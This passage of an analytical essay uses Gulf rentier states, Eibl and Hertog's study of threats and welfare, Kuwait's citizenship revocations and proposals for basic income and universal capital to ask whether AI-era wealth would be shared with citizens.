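Their main method, generalized synthetic control, estimates what would have happened to each threatened country without the threat. It first finds trends shared by countries that never faced one. It then measures how closely the threatened country followed those trends beforehand and projects its path forward. The estimated effect is the gap between that projection and what happened, which they averaged over the next 15 years.

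The table gives Eibl and Hertog's estimates. School enrolment is in percentage points, and equality of access to health care and basic education is on a scale from 0 to 4. The number of threatened countries behind each estimate is in brackets, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Type of threat | Secondary enrolment | Primary enrolment | Health equality | Education equality |
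|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the centre, oil-rich states | +15.0* (9) | +9.7* (7) | +0.25* (14) | +0.22* (16) |
| To the centre, oil-poor states | −0.5 (13) | −5.9* (8) | −0.01 (16) | −0.09 (16) |
| Separatist, oil-rich states | +0.4 (4) | −8.9* (3) | +0.06 (5) | +0.36* (5) |
| Separatist, oil-poor states | −5.5* (6) | +11.5* (4) | +0.05 (7) | −0.12* (7) |

Only oil-rich states with a threat to the centre improved on all four measures. Secondary enrolment there was 15 points higher than projected, a large effect, but it comes from nine countries. The results for states facing separatists come from even fewer countries, and two of these results do not fit the theory well. Education became more equal in oil-rich states that faced separatists, and primary enrolment rose in oil-poor ones, where Eibl and Hertog expected welfare to get worse if it changed at all. They have less confidence in the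 primary enrolment estimates, partly because even poor countries have found full enrolment easy to reach.

Eibl and Hertog's second method, difference-in-differences, compares how much outcomes changed in threatened and unthreatened countries. It let them treat oil income as a matter of degree instead of splitting countries into two groups. A threat to the centre again improved secondary enrolment and both kinds of equality only where oil rents were high, while the results for primary enrolment were unclear. The main findings held when they left out the Middle East and North Africa, and when they kept only the first case in each region in case rulers had copied their neighbours. The result for education equality was less robust than the others.

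The study has several limits that matter for AI. The effect appeared with left-wing movements, which demand redistribution, but not with religious or far-right ones, though the study included few of those. It also disappeared when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil rents with income from minerals or foreign aid. Those sums are much smaller, so the result may mean little, but it is a reason to be cautious about extending the finding to AI rents. The tests also measure schooling and health, not the government salaries through which Gulf states share most of their oil income.

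Eibl and Hertog also could not test whether an oil-rich ruler who faces no threat provides less than a ruler without oil. Drago and Laine quote the study's statement that oil-rich regimes will, other things being equal, enrich a small elite and provide little welfare. The study takes that premise from the formal models, and its results neither confirm nor refute it. The results do support the claim that threats lead oil-rich rulers to share more.

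### What AI could take away

If rulers share because they fear revolt, AI's effect on revolt matters more than its effect on tax. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could make states depend less on their people for both tax and security forces. It cites rentier states as examples of governments that need their citizens less because they have income other than tax. A government that badly mistreats the population its soldiers come from risks those soldiers refusing orders or letting it fall. Autonomous weapons would not refuse orders, and AI surveillance could find the organizers of a protest before it started.

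Oil freed Gulf rulers from needing their citizens' taxes, but they still had reason to fear a revolution. They needed migrants' work but could deport any who caused trouble, so migrants got wages and no share of the oil income. After AGI, a ruler might neither need people's work nor fear their anger, and the Gulf has no large group in that position to learn from.

A made-up example shows how much a ruler could be willing to share out of fear. He collects $60 billion a year in a state of 1.5 million citizens and cares only about how much he can expect to keep. He faces a 40% chance of losing everything, which welfare would cut to 10%. Without welfare, he can expect to keep 60% of $60 billion, or $36 billion. With it, he can expect to keep 90% of what is left after paying for it. He therefore gains from any welfare budget below $20 billion, or about $13,300 per citizen.

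Now suppose the ruler has machines that reduce the danger to 5% without any welfare. Even if welfare would remove the rest, it is worth at most $3 billion to him, or $2,000 per citizen. His income would have to grow to at least $400 billion before he would pay $20 billion again. If the machines removed the danger completely, he would pay nothing, however rich he became.

Drago and Laine reject the Gulf route for similar reasons. They argue that a ruler who shares under threat still has no economic reason to invest in people and can return to repression later. They add that surveillance and cheap drones would make armed uprisings hopeless, and conclude that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the intelligence curse.

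All of this is conjecture, because no state has yet relied on such machines to stay in power. The part about soldiers is plausible, but Eibl and Hertog's statistics do not test it directly, because they measure opposition movements and welfare, not the loyalty of armies. Eibl and Hertog also found that repression rose after every type of threat, in both rich and poor states. Oil-rich rulers have usually combined force with welfare, so better tools of force would not necessarily replace welfare at once.

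In the milder scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on dividends, government transfers or a basic income but lose their influence over the state and the economy. Gulf citizens already live somewhat like this. In the more extreme scenario, the state no longer serves human interests at all, and people struggle to meet even basic needs.

### Reasons the sharing might continue

Welfare has lasted long after the threat that produced it. Oman's leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the state still provides generous services. Scholars of welfare states have found the same persistence elsewhere. But one explanation Eibl and Hertog give is that cutting benefits would give opponents something to rally around, and a ruler who did not fear opponents would have less reason to worry about that. Rulers can also make small cuts without ending welfare, and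 Oman plans to introduce the Gulf's first personal income tax in January 2028.

People could therefore have more bargaining power in the years when AI is taking jobs but armies are still human, and benefits they won then might outlast that power. Irwin and colleagues similarly want governments to pass AI taxes early, before they lose the incentive to do so. We can only guess whether such benefits would survive the arrival of machine armies.

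In democracies, people can vote for a share of income without threatening a revolution. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work but do vote, and there is no obvious reason why voters replaced by AI would be less successful. It is less clear whether elections would still constrain governments. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people who pay little tax would find it harder to stop a government from reducing their rights, and that politicians would hold office while AI systems made most of the real decisions. They have no direct evidence for this, although Smith's finding that resource discoveries weakened democratic institutions is consistent with their concern.

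Norway is the best-known exception. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had a capable, largely honest civil service. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is evidence that institutions built before the money arrives can control it, which is encouraging for the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, but less so for China.

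But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norwegian governments still need people to work and pay tax, so Norway has never faced the situation that Drago and Laine describe.

The last argument is that growth could make generosity cheap. The payment that Nayebi uses as a yardstick, $12,000 a year for every American adult, would cost about 11% of US GDP today. If the economy were ten times larger, the same payment would cost 1.1%. A government with even a little goodwill might pay that even if it had no one to fear. The arithmetic is sound, but the growth and the goodwill are both assumptions. Equatorial Guinea's rulers could also have afforded clinics for a small population, and Sultan Said spent 0.8% of his budget on education while his oil income was rising.

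## How secure and how useful is a citizen's share?

Gulf governments share oil income with their citizens mainly through government jobs, so a citizen who cannot get one misses a large part of the share, even if the government keeps distributing the income.

### Citizens who came too late

In *When rentier patronage breaks down*, Hertog (2025) describes these outsider citizens as a new social class. The number of young citizens grew faster than government budgets. Mass dismissals are politically unrealistic, so governments kept their existing employees and hired fewer young citizens.

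Hertog found in *The end of the old social contract in the Gulf* (2023) that young people in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia have lost the informal job guarantee their parents had. Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE have more oil money per citizen and can better afford to keep hiring, but he expects them to face similar problems eventually.

According to Strategy&'s consultancy paper *Redefining the social contract*, 1.3 million of the 2.3 million Saudis who worked for private firms in late 2023 earned less than 5,000 riyals ($1,333) a month. The average Saudi in a government job earned more than 13,000. Government workers are often older, which explains some of the difference. But 5,000 riyals is below ESCWA's poverty line of about 5,400 for a Saudi household, so a family living on one such wage would count as poor.

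Private-sector pay for citizens is low partly because they compete with migrants. In early 2017, foreigners in private Saudi jobs earned about $1,000 a month on average, and Saudis about $2,000. A migrant can accept less because his family often spends the money in a cheaper country, and under *kafala* he cannot easily leave for a better offer. *Arab Gulf states* (Hertog 2014) identifies two main obstacles to private employment for citizens. Employers have access to cheap, easily controlled migrants, and governments share rent in ways that discourage private employment, especially through public jobs.

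Hertog also thinks the exclusion of young citizens helps explain the region's unrest since the late 2000s. The Arab Spring riots reached Bahrain and Oman (Winckler, 2024), two of the three states where the guarantee failed first. But Bahrain also distributes its wealth with a sectarian bias, so a shortage of jobs cannot fully explain the unrest there. Gulf governments responded with policies to replace foreign workers with citizens, which Winckler judges only partly successful.

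Some labour organizations that represent outsiders have begun to show solidarity with migrants. They have a practical reason, because migrants who can change employers can demand higher pay, which makes citizens look less expensive to hire by comparison. Citizens with secure government jobs have less to gain, and those who employ migrants in their homes would have to pay them more.

A government that responded to AI by guaranteeing everyone a public job could run into the same problem, because the guarantee would protect people who already had jobs much better than people still at school.

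### Losing citizenship itself

In May 2024, the emir of Kuwait, Sheikh Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He has since legislated by decree. Barnard's 2026 essay for ICWA is out of date in describing Kuwait as a democracy with frequent, hard-fought elections.

Kuwait's government has been reviewing citizenship files and withdrawing citizenship from people it says obtained it fraudulently. The largest round of 2026 reported here came in June and affected 2,193 people according to Basir (*Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees*, 2026), or 2,192 according to Arab Times (*Kuwait Strips Citizenship from 2,192 Individuals*, 2026). Basir also reports that dependents who gained nationality through these people lost it too. Another 415 people, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar, lost their citizenship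 in October (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*, 2026). The most recent round, on 6 December, affected 33 more (Arab Times, *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*, 2026).

Including 30 people in August, these rounds of citizenship revocations come to about 2,670 people, not counting dependents. The total since 2024 is higher and includes thousands of women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. The state has also targeted dual nationals and people whose claimed family ties it now doubts.

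Kuwait revokes citizenship under its nationality law, Amiri Decree No. 15 of 1959, which the government has amended. A Supreme Committee investigates the files, and the official gazette publishes the withdrawals, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 30 people* (2026). Someone who loses citizenship also loses the legal claim to everything reserved for Kuwaitis, such as housing benefits and preference for government jobs, unless the government makes an exception.

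Barnard's *From Minneapolis to Kuwait*, published in Fair Observer, argues much as Noria Research does that Kuwait is using citizenship to cut its welfare bill. As a rough illustration, in the invented state with $60 billion of rent and 1.5 million citizens, removing 2,670 citizens would save about $107 million and raise everyone else's share by only $71 a year. Removing 32,000, the number of women whose citizenship Kuwait has reviewed, would save $1.28 billion and raise the average share by $872, or about 2%.

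Money could therefore be one motive, but these sums are too small to show that it is the main one. Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) gives Barnard some support, because it reports that Kuwait is also trying to attract wealthy foreigners as residents, who would have no claim on the oil income.

Whatever the motive, the withdrawals make the share less secure even for people who keep it. Kuwaitis can plan for a lower oil price, but they can do little if an official reopens their grandfather's citizenship file.

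### Cash instead of jobs and cheap energy

Hertog considers guaranteed jobs and cheap energy wasteful as well as unequal, and the waste is easiest to see with fuel. Suppose a state could sell some fuel abroad for $1 but sells it at home for 30 cents. A citizen buys it for a trip worth 40 cents to him. He gains 10 cents, while the state gives up 70. If the state exported the fuel and gave him the 70 cents, he would be 60 cents better off at no extra cost to the state.

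In *The case for an Arabian Universal Basic Income*, Hertog (2020) proposes something similar for Kuwait. Each adult citizen outside government employment would receive about $700 a month, and each child about $230. Government workers' salaries already contain a large share of the rent, so they would receive about $200, enough to compensate them for higher energy bills. The slides for Hertog's *Reforming the Gulf rentier state* show that cutting energy subsidies by 1.8 billion dinars a year would pay for this (a dinar is worth a little over $3).

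The slides also estimate how much different households would gain. The table gives the annual gain per person, in dinars, for two-adult households whose energy use stays the same. The poorest group spends 450 to 1,049 dinars a month and the richest at least 3,450.

| Adults in government jobs | Poorest group | Richest group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,409 | 424 |
| One | 940 | 225 |
| Both | 471 | 26 |

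The average household in the poorest group has 3.9 members. If neither adult works for the government, the grants come to about 6,740 dinars a year, or 1,728 per person. Higher utility prices cost each person 319 dinars, leaving a gain of 1,409. In the richest group, higher prices cost 806 dinars per person, so a household with two government salaries barely gains.

Every group of citizens would gain from the reform, partly because businesses and foreign residents, who also use cheap energy now, would pay more and receive no grant. Hertog expects the loss to foreign households and the effect on firms to be small, and he wants Kuwait to enforce its minimum wage so that poor migrants can still afford energy. But the reform would make the system fairer among citizens by reserving more of the rent for them.

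He also expects the grant to draw citizens into private work. Kuwaitis earned about $1,400 a month more in government than in private firms. Under his plan, someone who left a government job would receive $500 a month more in grants, reducing the loss from leaving to about $900. Cutting the public payroll by 10% could add another $650 a month to adults' grants. If that went only to adults outside government, the loss would fall to about $250.

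This works only if the government stops hiring people just to share the rent. Otherwise it would pay for both the grants and the jobs. Cash might also be easier to take away than jobs, since a ruler can cut a payment without dismissing anyone. But a cut to a universal payment would affect everybody at once, whereas Gulf governments could stop hiring young people without cutting their parents' salaries.

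### Does living on rent erode skill and purpose?

Barnard says "Kuwaitis have been deskilled", and much of his evidence comes from his own classroom. Some of his teenage students could not tie their shoes or organize their school bags, because maids had always done both for them. Students paid tutors to do their homework, and when a teacher asked for a model volcano, many hired migrant craftsmen to build one.

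These observations come from one teacher at an international school, so they cannot show what most families are like. Barnard also cannot separate the effect of oil income from the effect of growing up with servants. Capable robots might affect children the way servants do, even if the adults in the household still worked.

Test results give his account some support. Barnard reports that Kuwait ranks near the bottom in international tests of writing, science and mathematics. In Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE, foreign-born pupils outscore nationals in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. But migrants who can bring their children are usually better paid and better educated, so the difference in scores partly reflects the parents' backgrounds. Smith's finding that education rose after resource discoveries also suggests that oil countries got more schooling than they otherwise would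 have. Poor teaching, or a job market that does not reward good marks, could explain why pupils still learn little.

The evidence on work is stronger. According to figures published in 2017, the share of citizens in the labour force ranged from 36% to 51% across the four Gulf states with the highest rents, compared with a world average of 69%. Unearned income can lower this share by letting people turn down work they dislike. A guaranteed government job has a different effect, because anyone who leaves it for a private firm gives up the salary, whereas an unconditional grant would continue.

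The Gulf's experience doesn't cleanly separate the two effects, because its citizens have received both kinds of rent together. Still, citizens take private jobs when government ones are scarce. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Oman moved its nationals into delivery, technical and managerial work, while Kuwait gave more of its nationals government jobs. Oman also has less oil money per person, so need may explain part of the difference.

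Trinidad and Tobago is a useful comparison because it has high oil and gas rents but does not depend on migrant labour. About 61% of its people were in the labour force, and it was the only high-rent exporter whose output per worker rose substantially between 1990 and 2010. Across oil exporters, higher rents were associated with falling productivity, but this association was no longer statistically significant after accounting for the share of migrants. This is tentative evidence that cheap migrant labour causes much of the harm that people attribute to unearned income.

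Barnard's evidence on wellbeing does not show that Kuwaitis are miserable. He cites the 2025 World Happiness Report, which ranked Kuwait 30th, and contrasts it with an InterNations survey that put Kuwait last of 53 countries. InterNations surveys expatriates, so its result is weak evidence about citizens. The happiness ranking is a national average, so it cannot isolate the effect of rent.

Barnard himself gives examples of Kuwaitis who did well. The painter Shurooq Amin built an international career, and Barnard credits state support with giving people like her the freedom to create. Fahed Al-Habib studied film in San Francisco on a government scholarship, then gave up state support and worked his way up to visual effects producer at Marvel. Barnard points out that nobody could follow Al-Habib's route in a world without work.

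Hertog argues for cash as a way to make private jobs more attractive, but after AGI there may be few such jobs. Cash would still be less wasteful than paying people for unnecessary office jobs and more equal than subsidizing their electricity, though it would not by itself give them a reason to learn.

### Income from capital or control of it

Even generous cash payments last only as long as a government is willing to make them. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research organization Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) therefore distinguish between giving people income from capital (the companies, machines and other assets that would earn most of the money) and giving them control of it.

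They place a basic income near the low end of a range of citizen control. Citizens can vote for a government that taxes and regulates firms, but they own none of the assets. A sovereign wealth fund gives somewhat more control because the state owns shares and can vote them. Under universal basic capital, citizens own shares themselves and receive dividends without going through the state. At the high end, each person would also have a "kill switch" that could shut down some of the machines.

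These schemes would give a hostile government different obstacles:

| Scheme | What a citizen has | What the government would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A regular payment | Stop paying |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A payment from state-owned shares | Keep the dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Shares in their own name | Confiscate the shares or tax them heavily |
| Capital with kill switches | Shares and a way to stop machines | Seize or disable the switches as well |

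A sovereign fund would be little safer than a basic income if someone took over the state, because the fund's votes and dividends belong to the state and would go to whoever controlled it. Trammell and Ho nevertheless rank the fund higher for control. A fund protects citizens better against a company moving abroad, because the state remains a shareholder wherever the company goes.

Owning shares individually is safer than having a claim that depends on citizenship, at least while courts protect property. A Kuwaiti who lost citizenship would lose any claim on the state's oil income, but would keep shares held in his own name unless the government confiscated those too. Shares in foreign companies would be harder to seize, although their value would depend on foreign governments.

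People can also lose shares by selling them, as some Kuwaitis did with their allotments during the stock market boom. Trammell and Ho suggest that a government could restrict sales, but an owner who cannot sell has less control.

Universal capital would also be expensive to set up. If assets returned 5% a year, paying one person Nayebi's $12,000 a year would require $240,000 in assets. Giving every American adult that much capital would take about $62 trillion, more than twice US GDP. A government could build up the holdings over time, but many people might need the income before it finished.

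The kill switch is meant to replace the power that workers have when they strike. Trammell and Ho admit that it "might sound cartoonish" and that a badly designed system could be extremely dangerous. As with a strike, one person using a switch alone would stop very little and might lose income or be punished. Millions of people would have to act together before the government could disable their switches.

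Trammell and Ho also give reasons to worry less about control. They don't think today's transfers to people who do not work have to end. Wealthy taxpayers could continue to enforce the rules against one another, and people who distrusted the government could use their basic income to buy shares.

Trammell and Ho give three reasons the state might provide the capital anyway. People might save too little, a few owners might gain dangerous political power, and a large fund might invest more cheaply than millions of individuals. The second reason matters most if the government is hostile. Spreading ownership early could make a takeover harder, but it would not stop a government that already controlled the courts and the army.

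### Citizens or residents?

Trammell and Ho write about paying "everyone" and about giving "citizens" control, but they don't settle whether foreign residents would qualify. That would determine whether a national AI dividend was a citizenship rent. Hertog's Kuwaiti grant is for citizens only, as was Altman's proposed American fund.

Alaska's oil fund, by contrast, pays all residents who meet a residence requirement (Kaznacheev 2026, *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth*). The state originally planned to pay long-standing residents more than newcomers, but the US Supreme Court struck that plan down in 1982. The dividend is small enough that sharing it with newcomers costs each existing resident little.

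A Gulf-sized dividend would make this much harder. If the invented state with 1.5 million citizens also had three million foreign residents, paying everyone equally would reduce each citizen's share from $40,000 to about $13,300. If foreigners made up only a tenth of its residents, the share would fall to $36,000. Citizens of a country with few foreigners might accept the smaller share, but they would have a reason to oppose letting in more.

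Under a residence rule, foreigners would also lose the dividend if they lost their right to stay. A government could therefore exclude them by cancelling their visas, even if the law promised them the same payment as citizens.
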